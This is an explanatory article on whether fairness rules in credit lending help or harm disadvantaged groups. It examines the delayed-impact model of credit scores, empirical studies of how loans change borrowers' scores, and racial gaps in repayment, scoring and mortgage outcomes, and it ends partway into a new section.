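| How scores are distributed within each group | A repayment adds 75 points and a default takes off 150 |
| How often people with a given score default, separately for each group | The lender's loss-to-profit ratio is 4 or 10 |
| The groups' shares of the population | A refusal leaves the score unchanged |

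The data therefore don't measure the harm itself, since the loans were simulated and nobody observed a score fall because of one. The repayment probabilities are also a stand-in, based on whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months, which isn't the same as defaulting on a new loan. The simulation shows that, if scores respond to loans as the model assumes, the gap between the two groups' scores was wide enough for equal approval rates to cause active harm. An 18% share was large enough to protect group A in the four-band example, but not with the 2003 scores.

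Liu has published the simulation's code in *delayedimpact*, so anyone who doubts the assumed values can change them. The New York Fed figures discussed earlier suggest that a fixed 150-point drop is too large for borrowers with low scores, which would make the simulation overstate the harm from lending to them.

Valdrighi and colleagues reran the model on the same scores, but weighted the groups at 12% and 88%, set the lender's ratio at 5, and took 50 points off the score of every refused applicant. They also compared two fairness goals, reducing the higher of the two groups' refusal rates and making the rates equal.

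The lender's choice of goal mattered a great deal for white applicants. When the lender aimed to reduce the higher refusal rate, it lowered the cutoff for Black applicants and left the cutoff for white applicants at about 600. When it aimed for equality, it also raised the cutoff for white applicants, to 700 at a moderate weight on fairness. Under the first goal, with a repayment still adding 75 points, the lender could lower the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580. Once borrowers' scores had changed and the lender applied the same cutoffs again, it did at least as well with this reduction as with any smaller one.

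This suggests that a limited increase in lending to the disadvantaged group needn't be bad for the lender, but it is weaker evidence about borrowers, because the fairness measure counts refusals rather than changes in scores. The 50-point penalty for a refusal also favours lending, because it lowers the repayment probability above which a loan is better than a refusal from 67% to 44%. Liu and colleagues consider the real effect of a refusal small compared with that of a default, but a 50-point drop is a third of their default penalty.

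### If the lender underestimates group A

So far, the lender has known every applicant's repayment probability. Suppose instead that it systematically underestimates group A's scores. Liu and colleagues prove that it will then approve fewer people in the group than it would with accurate scores, under both the profit-maximising rule and equal approval rates. The same is true under equal opportunity if the lender also underestimates the share of expected repayers it approves.

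Underestimation makes a fairness rule more likely to help for two reasons. Without a rule, the lender refuses loans that would benefit both it and the borrower, so there is more for the rule to correct. With a rule, the lender is more reluctant to approve group A's lower-ranked applicants.

Suppose the lender in the four-band example underestimates group A. It thinks each band repays at the rate of the band below it, and the bottom band at only 20%. Without an equal-approval rule, it approves 5% of the group instead of 20%, and the group's average rises by 3.2 points instead of 9.4. Any approval rate between 5% and about 53% would do at least as well for the group as having no rule. With accurate scores, that range was 20% to 42.5%.

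The effect on the equal-approval rule is even larger. When group A is a tenth of applicants, the lender now stops at a common approval rate of 40% because lending to the bottom band looks too expensive. Group A's average rises by 10.9 points. With accurate scores, the same rule lowered it by 7.1 points.

In practice, this argument supports a fairness rule when the lender underestimates group A's scores and counts against one when the lender overestimates them. Coots and colleagues found that their model overestimated the risk of lending to women, which strengthens the case for a rule, but underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, which weakens it.

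The 2003 scores, too, seem to overestimate how likely Black borrowers were to repay, at least relative to white borrowers. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a profit-maximising lender needed a cutoff of about 655 for Black applicants and about 600 for white applicants, which implies that Black borrowers around those scores repaid less often than white borrowers with the same score.

The lender's accuracy is also fixed in the model, but a fairness rule might change it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises a 2022 finding by Fu and colleagues that requiring equal results from an algorithm can reduce a firm's incentive to invest in accuracy. Everyone can then be worse off, including the group the requirement was meant to protect. Unlike the harm in Corollary 3.3, this harm doesn't depend on the group being small or on how defaults affect credit scores.

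### Too much lending or too little?

Later work often cites the paper by Liu and colleagues as proof that fairness rules can harm the groups they are meant to help. In the paper's theorems, all of the active harm comes from too much lending. The lender approves people who are likely to default, and the defaults lower their scores. Refusing people can cause only relative harm, as in Corollary 3.6, because a refusal leaves their scores unchanged.

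*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) correctly describes the mechanism as extra loans to people whom the bank would otherwise have refused because they were likely to default. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, instead present the paper as an argument about selection bias, in which lenders train their models only on applicants they accepted in the past and so overestimate some groups' creditworthiness. Selection bias is a real problem, but these theorems don't depend on it, because they assume the lender knows every repayment probability exactly. Kozodoi and colleagues make the relevant point elsewhere in their discussion, that equal approval rates will produce more defaults in a group that is less able to repay.

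*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes the result as a long-term negative effect on disadvantaged groups. Liu and colleagues use similar language, but their theorems cover only one round of lending.

In other models, the harm does come from a lack of credit. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), a historically disadvantaged group may struggle to rebuild its credit because lenders refuse it loans. Lenders that maximise profit separately in each group can then widen the gap, as the better-off group improves and the worse-off group declines. Under these assumptions, profit-seeking can itself be harmful, and a rule that increases lending to the disadvantaged group could prevent a decline instead of causing one.

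## What does getting a loan do to real borrowers near the cutoff?

In the model, a default takes 150 points off a borrower's score, a repayment adds 75, and a refusal changes nothing. Credit files show how far scores move after a missed payment, and a few studies compare people who got a loan with very similar people who didn't. A 150-point penalty is about right for borrowers with middling scores, but there is much less evidence for the other two values. The studies also suggest that a new loan can make people fall behind on debts they already have, an effect the model leaves out.

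### How far scores fall after a missed payment

The best recent figures on how falling behind on a loan affects credit scores come from American student loans. The government paused payments on federal student loans in 2020 and kept missed payments off credit files for a year after payments resumed, so they began to appear only in early 2025. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares borrowers' scores before and after a loan was first reported as 90 or more days late. Scores fell by an average of 74 points for borrowers who started below 620, 140 points for those between 620 and 719, and 177 points for those above 720.

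The New York Fed's earlier figures, for 2016 to 2019, show a similar pattern, but the drop levelled off at 165 to 171 points for scores of 660 and above. The model's 150-point drop is therefore close for borrowers in the middle of the range, about double the actual drop for those below 620, and slightly too small for those at the top.

The average credit score of borrowers who went on to default on federal student loans fell 91 points, from 567 to 476, between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Default on these loans takes about nine months of missed payments.

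All of these are before-and-after comparisons, and people who stop paying one debt often stop paying others. Of the new defaulters who had a credit card, 56% were also behind on a card. Those other debts probably caused some of the drop, so a default on a single loan may cause a smaller drop than the averages suggest.

The damage can also last. Stefania Albanesi, co-author of the default-rate study described earlier, says in IBJ's *Millions of Americans hit with bad credit after missed student loan payments* that credit scores can drop quickly but recover very slowly, even after people start paying again.

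### What a repaid loan adds

The 75-point gain is harder to check. When the government marked delinquent student loans as current in 2020, the median score of the borrowers concerned rose by 74 points in a year, from 501 to 575. This doesn't confirm the 75-point gain, because these borrowers hadn't repaid anything. Their scores rose because the change removed a delinquency from their files, so the rise is a second estimate of how far a delinquency lowers an already low score. It agrees well with the average drops for borrowers with scores below 620, which were 74 points in 2025 and 87 in 2016 to 2019.

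Borrowers who were up to date on their payments throughout 2019 are a slightly better guide. Their median score stayed roughly flat from then until the end of 2024, although their loans were in good standing for most of that time. This suggests that a person with a clean record may gain much less than 75 points from one more good account, but the evidence is weak because a loan in good standing isn't the same as a loan paid off.

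The borrower's break-even point depends heavily on the size of the gain. The table gives break-even points, as percentages, for the measured drops from 2025 combined with two possible gains, the model's 75 points and half of that, which Valdrighi and colleagues also tried.

| Starting score | Average drop after a missed payment | Break-even if a repayment adds 75 | Break-even if it adds 37.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
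| Below 620 | 74 | 50% | 66% |
| 620–719 | 140 | 65% | 79% |
| Above 720 | 177 | 70% | 83% |

For borrowers below 620, halving the gain brings the break-even point back almost exactly to the model's two thirds. In the four-band example, a smaller drop in the bottom band turned group A's average loss at a 70% approval rate into a gain of 4.2 points. If every repayment adds 37.5 points instead of 75, that gain becomes a loss of 12.1. Whether equal approval rates do active harm therefore depends as much on the gain from repaying as on the size of the drop at low scores, and these credit-file figures don't measure the gain from repaying.

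### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Adding up repayments and defaults could give the wrong answer even with good figures for both, because a loan may affect a borrower in other ways. A more direct test is to compare people who got a loan with people who didn't. But lenders approve the applicants they consider safer, so the two groups would have fared differently anyway.

A lender's cutoff can be used to estimate how getting a loan affects borrowers. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 600 or more. Applicants at 599 and 601 are nearly the same kind of borrower, but only the one at 601 gets the loan. Income, past debts and everything else should change gradually as the score rises, so if later missed payments jump at 600, the loan is the likely cause. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

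The cutoff rarely determines exactly who gets a loan. Some people above it fail a later check, and some below it borrow from another lender. Researchers correct for this by dividing the change in the outcome at the cutoff by the change in the chance of getting a loan. For example, if being just above the cutoff raises the chance of a loan by 45 percentage points and lowers the average score by 9 points, the estimated effect on people who got a loan because they were just above it is −9/0.45, or −20 points.

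The method fails if applicants can manipulate which side of the cutoff they land on, so researchers check whether an unusually large number fall just above it. It also measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. This makes it fairly useful for studying fairness rules that lower a cutoff slightly, because those rules bring in exactly these people. It is less useful for studying a rule that leads a lender to approve applicants far below the cutoff, as equal approval rates did in the four-band example when group A was small.

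### Payday loans in the UK

Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, applied this design to almost the whole British payday market in 2012 and 2013. The average loan was £260 for 17 days, at an annual rate of around 500%. The financial regulator had collected the lenders' records and matched them to credit files. This gave the researchers data on 735,192 first-time applicants and the cutoffs that lenders had used. Applicants didn't know the cutoffs and didn't cluster above them. Because the data covered nearly every lender, the researchers could see when a refused applicant got a loan somewhere else.

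Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of getting a payday loan within a week by 45 percentage points. For the first two or three months, the loan gave borrowers slight relief, with fewer defaults on other debts. But between six and twelve months after applying, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on another debt than they would have been without the loan. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to exceed their overdraft limit, and the share of their non-payday debt in default rose by about a fifth.

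Their credit scores fell by 25.7 points more than they would have without the loan. But British lenders don't share one standard score as American lenders largely do, and most don't rely on the credit bureau's score when they decide on a loan. The scale also differs from FICO's, so 25.7 points can't be compared directly with 150 or 75. Still, the direction of the change is clear enough and consistent with the missed payments.

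In British payday lending, the lender's break-even point appears to have been below the borrower's, so profit-seeking alone caused harm. Lenders were willing to approve applicants just above the cutoff without a fairness rule requiring it, and on average the loan made those borrowers worse off by this measure. Lowering such a cutoff to equalise approval rates would probably have harmed more people.

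Part of the reason seems to be that borrowers took on more debt. In the six months after getting a payday loan, they applied for other credit about 50% more often and ended up with more personal loans and credit cards. The researchers can't tell whether approval encouraged people to apply or whether other firms started sending them offers.

The results predate Britain's 2015 price cap on payday loans, so today's loans may do less damage. The results also leave out the value of having cash in an emergency. A borrower who uses a loan to fix a car and keep a job may be better off despite a lower credit score. Gathergood and colleagues describe American research on payday loans as very mixed, with some studies finding more hardship and others finding that the loans help people cope with disasters and emergencies.

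### A lower score without a missed payment

A loan can also lower a borrower's credit score before the borrower has had time to miss a payment. *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2017) studies a British lender whose first-time borrowers typically took £200 for six months, at annual rates that averaged above 700%. The lender's stores assigned applicants to loan officers at random, and some officers were more lenient than others, so two similar applicants could get different decisions. Comparing the customers of lenient and strict officers therefore gives an estimate of the loan's effect.

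The sample had 51,355 first-time applicants and 326 loan officers. For the average applicant, taking the loan lowered the credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter, about 25 points from the sample's average of 539. Repayment hadn't worsened in that quarter; if anything, it had improved. The researchers think the score fell because the loan itself marks a person as a bad risk, since people who use this kind of credit default more often on average.

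The 2017 draft also found that the average borrower defaulted more later. The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2020), reports no effect on later repayment but still finds lower credit scores and less bank credit. Based on the published results, banks treated these borrowers as riskier even though they had not become so.

The model has no term for this effect, though adding one is easy. If taking a loan costs $c$ points however it turns out, the expected change becomes

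$$\Delta = 75p - 150(1-p) - c.$$

With $c = 25$, the borrower's break-even point rises from 67% to 78%, just short of the lender's 80%. The value 25 is only an illustration, because the British score is on its own scale. Almost nobody would then be between the two break-even points, where a fairness rule can help. A penalty of this kind is plausible for very expensive loans, which other lenders read as a warning sign, but it would be a mistake to assume it for every loan.

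Borrowers who already had poor credit scores didn't suffer this penalty. Liberman and colleagues also used the lender's minimum score as a cutoff. Crossing it raised the chance of getting a loan by about 25 percentage points but made no difference to borrowers' credit scores, either immediately or a year later. Other lenders learn little from another expensive loan on the file of someone they already consider high risk.

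This conflicts with the 25.7-point fall at the payday cutoffs. Gathergood and colleagues point out that the single lender had only about 2.3% of the market and offered longer loans than most, and that its data couldn't show whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere. If many did, both groups in the comparison include borrowers, and a real effect would look smaller than it is. That makes the market-wide study the better guide to payday loans in general, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that all high-interest borrowing causes a 25.7-point fall.

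### Loans meant to build credit

A credit-builder loan should be the most likely kind of loan to produce the model's gain from repayment. The customer usually pays first and gets the money afterwards. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of one such loan at a credit union in St. Louis. The credit union put $600 in a locked account, the customer paid about $54 a month for a year, and after each payment the credit union released $50 of the $600. It reported the payments to the credit bureaus as it would for any instalment loan (one with fixed regular payments).

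The researchers couldn't force anyone to take the loan, so they randomised how easy it was to get. Of 1,531 interested members, 789 could open one immediately. The other 742 were told they first had to take an online course of about 50 minutes, though staff didn't enforce this. In the first group, 30% took the loan, compared with 12% in the second. The researchers used this 18-percentage-point difference to estimate the loan's effect.

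Among people who already had a credit score, those with easy access to a loan ended up 1.9 points lower on average, with a standard error of 2.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the effect differed between participants. The researchers used machine learning to search for characteristics that predicted who gained and who lost, and the clearest was how much instalment borrowing people had done before the trial. After six months, easy access had raised scores by 15 points in the third of participants who had borrowed least this way, and lowered them by 17 points in the third who had borrowed most.

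Those figures average over everyone with easy access, including the majority who didn't take the loan. Burke and colleagues scale the 15 points up to an effect of about 70 to 80 points on the people who took it. This is the closest these studies come to measuring the model's +75, and the two figures match. The match is partly luck, since the margin of error runs from under 15 points to over 150. The difference between the two kinds of borrower had also faded by 18 months, and the estimate includes people who paid late, whereas the model's 75 points are for a repaid loan.

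The same scaling gives a loss of roughly 90 points for the most indebted third. This seems to be mainly because they fell further behind on their other loans. The credit-builder loan tied up little of their money, since they could get most of each payment back immediately, but 64% of participants had less than $54 in their accounts at the credit union when they joined.

In the model, a borrower who repays the new loan gains 75 points, whatever happens to their older debts. The trial and the payday study both suggest that leaving out those debts is a mistake. A lender's records could show a loan repaid on time even though the borrower's score had fallen because of a missed car payment.

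The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator that funded the trial, used a simpler split, comparing people with and without existing debt. According to its *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020), easy access to the loan raised credit scores by 8.9 points for people without debt and lowered them by 3.1 points for people with debt. Yet among those who took the loan, people without debt were more likely to pay it late, at 45% against 36%. A prediction based only on repayments and defaults on the new loan would have been wrong about which group benefited.

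Some participants had no score, which the model doesn't allow for. Only 40% of those without debt had a score at the start, and easy access raised that group's chance of having one by about a quarter. For people without a score, the main benefit of a loan may be that it gives them one, so lenders can assess them.

The trial also shows that before-and-after figures can mislead. People who took the loan later had scores about 11 points higher than similar people who didn't. Since the loan's average effect was zero, Burke and colleagues conclude that it attracted people whose credit was already improving. A lender would therefore be wrong to attribute the 11-point difference to its loan.

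### What a refusal costs

These studies compare approval with refusal, which is the comparison a fairness rule changes. None compares refusal with never having applied. Getting the loan left the British payday applicants with lower credit scores than being refused did, whatever effect refusal itself had. That doesn't fit well with the 50-point penalty for refusal that Valdrighi and colleagues assumed, at least for this kind of loan, though the scores are on different scales and can't be compared exactly.

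Refused applicants' scores can change too. The baseline decline in the payday sample was about 32 points over three years. People often apply for a payday loan because they are already in financial trouble, so a refusal may not be the cause if their score then falls.

Applicants refused by one lender sometimes borrow from another. About 51% of the payday applicants got a loan from the first lender they tried, but 63% had got one somewhere by the end of the data. An equal-approval rule at one lender may therefore change where people borrow more than whether they borrow. If the alternative is a more expensive lender, approval could help even when the loan is risky. Gathergood and colleagues summarise American studies which found that people in states that banned payday loans turned to bounced cheques and costly overdrafts, or missed payments. In their own British results, however, payday loans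 led to more borrowing elsewhere.

The cost of a bad credit record is easier to see. Lewis (2025), in *Credit scores decline for millions as US student loan collections restart*, lists car loans, mortgages, credit cards and car insurance among the things that become more expensive or harder to get. Many landlords and employers also check credit histories. Burke and colleagues report that in late 2021, the typical rate on a four-year, $10,000 loan for a new car was 16.1% for someone with a score in the 500s and 10.2% for someone with a score between 620 and 659. The borrower with the lower score would pay about $1,400 more in interest.

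But a further drop may change little for someone whose score is already very low. More than half of the borrowers newly behind on student loans in early 2025 had started below 620, and most lenders would probably have refused them anyway, according to Liberty Street Economics. The 2.4 million who had started above 620 suffered the worst immediate loss of access. If outcome fairness is about access to credit rather than credit scores, lending to people with very low scores may do less harm than the model implies, because many of them have little access to lose. A new default would still delay their return to a clean record.

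### Which loans and borrowers fit the model

The outcome curve bends downwards because, in the model, a loan helps people with high scores and hurts people with low ones. The payday data allow a rough test of this. Gathergood and colleagues compared applicants who got a loan with those who didn't across the whole range of lenders' scores, adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. The table adds up their estimates for selected tenths of applicants.

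| Applicants ranked by the lender's score | Credit score change associated with a payday loan |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | −58 |
| Third tenth | −25 |
| Fifth tenth | −14 |
| Sixth tenth (contains the cutoff) | −7 |
| Eighth tenth | +5 |
| Highest tenth | +16 |

The slope matches the model's prediction, but the point where losses turn into gains is doubtful. Away from the cutoff, loan approval is not close to random, and the researchers expect their estimates there to be biased. The table gives −7 for the sixth tenth, while the more reliable comparison at the cutoff gave −25.7. If every figure in the table is too high by that same gap of about 19 points, even the highest tenth would lose about 3 points, and the curve would fall from the start.

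The credit-builder trial found no sign that people with higher credit scores gain more. After 12 months, easy access had raised scores by about 8 points in the third of participants with the lowest starting scores and lowered them by about 8 points in the third with the highest, though this difference could be due to chance. Existing debt predicted who gained much better than starting scores did.

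Home loans seem to follow a different pattern. Freddie Mac (2022), the American mortgage company, found that first-time buyers' credit scores fall on average after the purchase and then rise. Measuring scores too soon after the purchase would therefore make a good mortgage look harmful. In its data, the best single predictor of a later drop of 60 points or more was the buyer's debt relative to income when the loan began. This is only a correlation, but the credit-builder trial also pointed to existing debt as a weakness.

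The model works best for an ordinary loan to someone with a middling score and few other debts, whose result depends mainly on whether they repay. It makes very expensive loans look better for borrowers than they are, because such loans can lower a borrower's score or make other debts harder to repay even when the lender makes money. The model is also unreliable for people with heavy existing debts, and it leaves out people with no score.

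Few of these studies compare effects by race or sex, so they can't show whether the same loan helps one group more than another. Gathergood and colleagues found no difference between men and women in how payday loans affected defaults or credit scores, but this result came from the adjusted comparison rather than the cutoff. In the credit-builder trial, about 88% of participants were Black, leaving fewer than 200 others for comparison. After six months, the estimated effect of easy access was −1 point for Black participants and −10 for everyone else, but the second estimate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 27 points.

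## Why can borrowers with the same score or the same loan fare differently, and does that show bias?

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files to census answers and tax returns for more than 25 million Americans, a much larger set of records than the cutoff studies used. These records show how much repayment differs between racial groups, but not how any single loan affected a borrower.

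Most of their results cover people born between 1978 and 1985, whom they could also match to their parents. They had a snapshot of each person's credit file every four years from 2004 to 2020. Each snapshot included a VantageScore 4.0, a credit score that competes with FICO and uses the same 300–850 scale.

### Gaps that open before most people have borrowed much

| Group | Average score in 2020 | At least 90 days late on an account in the four years before age 30 |
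|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% |
| White | 719 | 36% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% |
| Black | 621 | 73% |
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 740 | 20% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 630 | 62% |

Parental income doesn't account for the racial gaps in credit scores. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as white people whose parents were at the 25th. Scores also depend on where a person grew up. Among the 100 largest counties, average scores ranged from 627 for people from Baltimore to 724 for those from Bergen County, New Jersey. Men and women had nearly identical scores.

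These gaps don't seem to start with a lack of early access to credit. About nine in ten Americans have a credit file by age 30, with little difference between groups, and at that age Black Americans had an average of 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white Americans. Bakker and colleagues reweighted Black people's files to match white people's on one feature after another. The type and age of the first account explained 1% of the gap in scores among people in their twenties, while late payments, debts in collection and bankruptcies explained 65%.

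The most common late payments were phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to collection, rather than loan payments. People with such debts owed $984 on average. Someone who has never defaulted on a loan can therefore have a damaged score when applying for a first car loan. The damage also lasts, since the score gap between Black and white Americans is 95 points at age 25 and still 92 at age 60. Liu and colleagues' model simply starts with group A scoring lower, and unpaid household bills are part of the reason a real group might.

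### How much do income, wealth and upbringing explain?

Having less money explains some, but not most, of the gap in missed payments between Black and white people. Bakker and colleagues ranked people by household income and found that delinquency rates fell by 0.35 percentage points with each higher percentile. Black people in their twenties ranked about 16 percentiles below white people on average, which accounts for roughly 5.5 points of the 37-point gap in delinquency, or 15%. Allowing for 100,000 different paths that income could take over five years raised the explained share to 19%. Adding savings and other wealth raised it to 33%, in a much smaller sample of about 7,200 people.

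Even among people with household incomes above $300,000 in each of five years, Black people were still 37 percentage points more likely to fall behind than white people. This estimate is rough because the group had only about 4,100 people of all races. The income data were also annual, so they couldn't be used to identify people who earned enough over the year but had no money in the week a bill arrived.

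Where borrowers grew up explains more, at least for the differences between counties. To separate the effect of a place from the kind of families who choose it, Bakker and colleagues compared children whose families moved when they were different ages. Each extra year of childhood in the new county raised a child's later repayment rate by about 0.02 percentage points for every point by which that county's repayment rate was higher. Over 25 years, that adds up to about half the difference between the counties. Comparing siblings who made the same move at different ages gave nearly the same result. Moving after the mid-twenties made no difference.

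Adult income accounted for at most about a tenth of this effect. Growing up among people who paid their bills on time seems to help even people who don't go on to earn more, though it is less clear why. Knowledge of interest, inflation and diversification explained very little of the racial gap in missed payments. In a survey of 702 young adults, requests from friends and family for financial help explained more of the gap, but such requests may be a sign that the whole network is short of money.

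The evidence on place applies only partly to race. Black and white children who grew up in counties with smaller racial gaps in repayment had smaller gaps as adults, in proportion to the years they spent there. This doesn't show how much of the national gap comes from childhood. But it does mean that two applicants with the same income and savings can still differ in how likely they are to repay, for reasons that began long before they applied.

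### The same score, but different repayment

Those differences matter more to a lender because the credit score doesn't capture them fully. Among people with a score of 650 in 2016, 61% of Black people were at least 90 days late on some account over the next four years, compared with 52% of Hispanic people, 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. At the same score, 54% of people with parents in the bottom fifth by income fell that far behind, compared with 43% of those with parents in the top fifth.

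So the score is not calibrated across groups, contrary to the assumption in Liu and colleagues' model. It makes Black borrowers look safer relative to white borrowers than they turn out to be, and Bakker and colleagues estimate that using race as a predictor would widen the average score gap from 100 points to about 130. The 2003 scores seemed to err in the same direction. These figures count a missed payment on any account, though, including a phone bill, so they aren't default rates on a new loan.

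VantageScore's own analysis, published in 2022, found no such gap. It used the racial make-up of each person's ZIP code in place of the person's race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result, then showed that using ZIP codes was the main reason for it. When they used each person's own race, the gap appeared. A ZIP code average blurs the comparison because it mixes Black and white residents of the same area.

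The gap may also depend on who is in the sample. Blattner and Nelson (2024), in *How Costly is Noise?*, didn't find it among mortgage applicants, who tend to have better credit than the general population.

### Why careful payers can still score too low

A score can be too generous to a group at every level and still give low scores to members of that group who always pay. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports such low scores from an earlier version of the study. Among 25-year-olds with no missed payments before or after, Black people scored more than 30 points below white people, and Hispanic people scored 13 points below. The gap for Black people shrinks by more than half by middle age.

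Suppose there are only two scores, 600 and 700, and 100 people in each group. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 600 | 80 | 20 |
| People scoring 700 | 20 | 80 |
| Share of those at 600 who will pay on time | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those at 700 who will pay on time | 70% | 80% |
| Total who will pay on time | 46 | 74 |
| Average score of those who will pay on time | 630 | 686 |

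At each score, group A pays less often than group B, so the score overstates group A's likelihood of paying compared with group B's. But 32 of the 46 people in group A who will pay have a score of 600, as do 48 others who won't pay, and the information in their files doesn't distinguish those who will pay from those who won't. As a result, people who will pay score 56 points lower on average in group A than in group B.

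Correcting one of these errors makes the other worse. If the scoring company lowered group A's scores to match the group's repayment, group A's 46 reliable payers would fall further behind group B's. If it raised the scores to help those payers, it would overstate the group's repayment even more. Perfect calibration wouldn't close the gap either. If group A paid at group B's rates, 50% at a score of 600 and 80% at 700, its reliable payers would still score 58 points lower on average, because more of them are at 600. Horwich connects this to Kleinberg's proof that no risk score can remove both errors while the groups' underlying delinquency rates differ, unless it predicts everyone perfectly.

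Economists call the first error calibration bias and the second balance bias. People can correctly cite the same data to argue either that credit scores are biased against Black borrowers or that they are biased in their favour.

### Thin files make the score noisier

Group A's reliable payers would benefit from information that tells them apart from the others. A *thin file*, one with few accounts or a short history, contains little such information. According to Blattner and Nelson, scores are noisier predictors of default for groups that lenders have historically underserved, mainly because their files hold less information rather than because the scoring formula fits them badly. Bakker and colleagues say that thin files lump minority borrowers with good repayment records together with riskier people.

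Noise alone can make equal approval rates produce unequal results, even when two groups are equally likely to repay. Suppose half the borrowers in each group have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 50% chance. Lenders can use the files to tell these borrowers apart in group B but not in group A, so everyone in group A gets the same score, which correctly implies an average chance of 70%.

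Group A is no riskier than group B here, but the lender knows less about its members. A lender that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment would approve the safer half of group B and nobody in group A. With the model's gain of 75 points for a repayment and loss of 150 for a default, group B's average score would rise by 26.25 points and group A's wouldn't change. If a rule made the lender approve half of each group, it would have to choose group A's borrowers more or less at random, and 15 of 50 would default, compared with 5 of 50 in group B. Group A's average score would then rise by only 3.75 points.

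Better data or better models could therefore narrow the gap in results without any fairness rule. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut disparities in mortgage approval rates by about half. Albanesi and Vamossy found that a machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a standard credit score, especially for young, low-income and minority borrowers, partly because it handled sparse data better. More information would, however, lower some people's scores, because their thin credit files now make them look safer than they are.

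### When a recession hits some borrowers harder

On the day of the decision, even a perfectly informed lender can only estimate a borrower's chances of repaying. Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Minority Homeowners in the Housing Boom and Bust*, followed people who took out mortgages between 2004 and 2008 in seven large American housing markets. They had each borrower's credit score before the loan, mortgage terms, and yearly credit records up to 2009.

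About 5% of home buyers' yearly records showed a foreclosure, which begins when a lender moves to take back a home because the borrower has stopped paying. The table shows the gap in foreclosure rates between Black or Hispanic buyers and white buyers as the researchers compared increasingly similar borrowers.

| Borrowers compared | Black–white foreclosure gap, percentage points | Hispanic–white foreclosure gap, percentage points |
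|---|---|---|
| All home buyers | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Similar credit score, income, debts, loan and house | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Also similar loan cost, lender and neighbourhood | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Also similar home equity and employment rate for their group | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The drop from 4.2 to 3.0 points came entirely from accounting for whether the loan was high-cost. That could mean expensive loans push people into foreclosure, or that lenders charged more to borrowers whose risk the other figures didn't reflect. The size of the monthly payment alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers had already matched borrowers on their payments relative to income.

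In the last row, the gap depended on the local employment rate for the borrower's own racial group, not on the rate for the whole county. In a recession, then, a Black borrower and a white borrower with the same score and loan, living on the same street, could still face different chances of losing their jobs. A lender could have treated them identically in 2006 and seen very different results in 2009.

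The remaining gaps weren't spread evenly. Black buyers with none of the main risk factors, such as a subprime score or debt payments above 45% of income, had no higher foreclosure rate than similar white buyers. Gaps were widest for homes bought in 2006, at the peak of the boom, even after allowing for the later fall in prices. Bayer and colleagues think that the easy credit of those years drew in minority households with little to fall back on, but they couldn't see anyone's savings. (These figures come from the 2016 article. The journal published a short corrigendum in 2017.)

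Kermani and Wong (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Housing Returns*, have better evidence on savings. They looked at adjustable-rate mortgages, whose monthly payment changes when the interest rate resets. When payments changed, minority homeowners were substantially more likely to default than white homeowners, and lenders could have predicted little of that difference from what they knew when they made the loans. Household surveys also showed that minority homeowners had less cash and less stable incomes.

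This seems to conflict with the finding by Bakker and colleagues that income and wealth explain at most about a third of the racial gap in missed payments. But they mostly counted unpaid household bills among people in their twenties. A mortgage payment is far larger, and a few months without work can leave someone unable to make it even if they can still pay a phone bill. A shortage of available cash may well matter more for mortgages than for small debts.

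### The same mortgage at a different price

Borrowers can also start with nearly the same interest rate and end up paying different ones. Many American mortgages have a fixed rate for 30 years, but when market rates fall, the borrower can refinance, replacing the old loan with a cheaper one. Refinancing requires a new application, a new credit check and usually some fees.

*Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy* (Gerardi, Willen and Zhang, 2021) found that between 2005 and 2020, Black borrowers with mortgages insured by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two companies that back much of the American market, paid interest rates almost half a percentage point higher than white borrowers did. On a balance of $200,000, that is nearly $1,000 a year. At the end of 2012 the gap was about 0.6 points. If every borrower had received the average market rate on the day of the loan, whatever their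 race or risk, that gap would have shrunk by only about 15%.

Most of the gap arose later. In an average quarter, 1.71% of all borrowers refinanced, and the share was 0.75 percentage points lower among Black borrowers than among white borrowers. White borrowers were also more likely to replace their mortgages by selling and moving. In November 2008, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy mortgage securities to bring rates down. Over the next six months, the average mortgage rate fell by 0.21 percentage points for white borrowers and 0.09 for Black borrowers.

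About 80% of the difference in refinancing is associated with measured factors, including lower credit scores, lower incomes and less home equity. Score feedback can add to the cost of an earlier setback, because a borrower who missed payments may be unable to refinance into a cheaper loan. A small difference remained between Black and white borrowers in the same ZIP code with the same score, income and gender.

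A regulator who compared approval rates and opening interest rates would find little of this. Several studies that Gerardi and colleagues cite estimate racial differences in the opening rate at 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points.

### The return on the house

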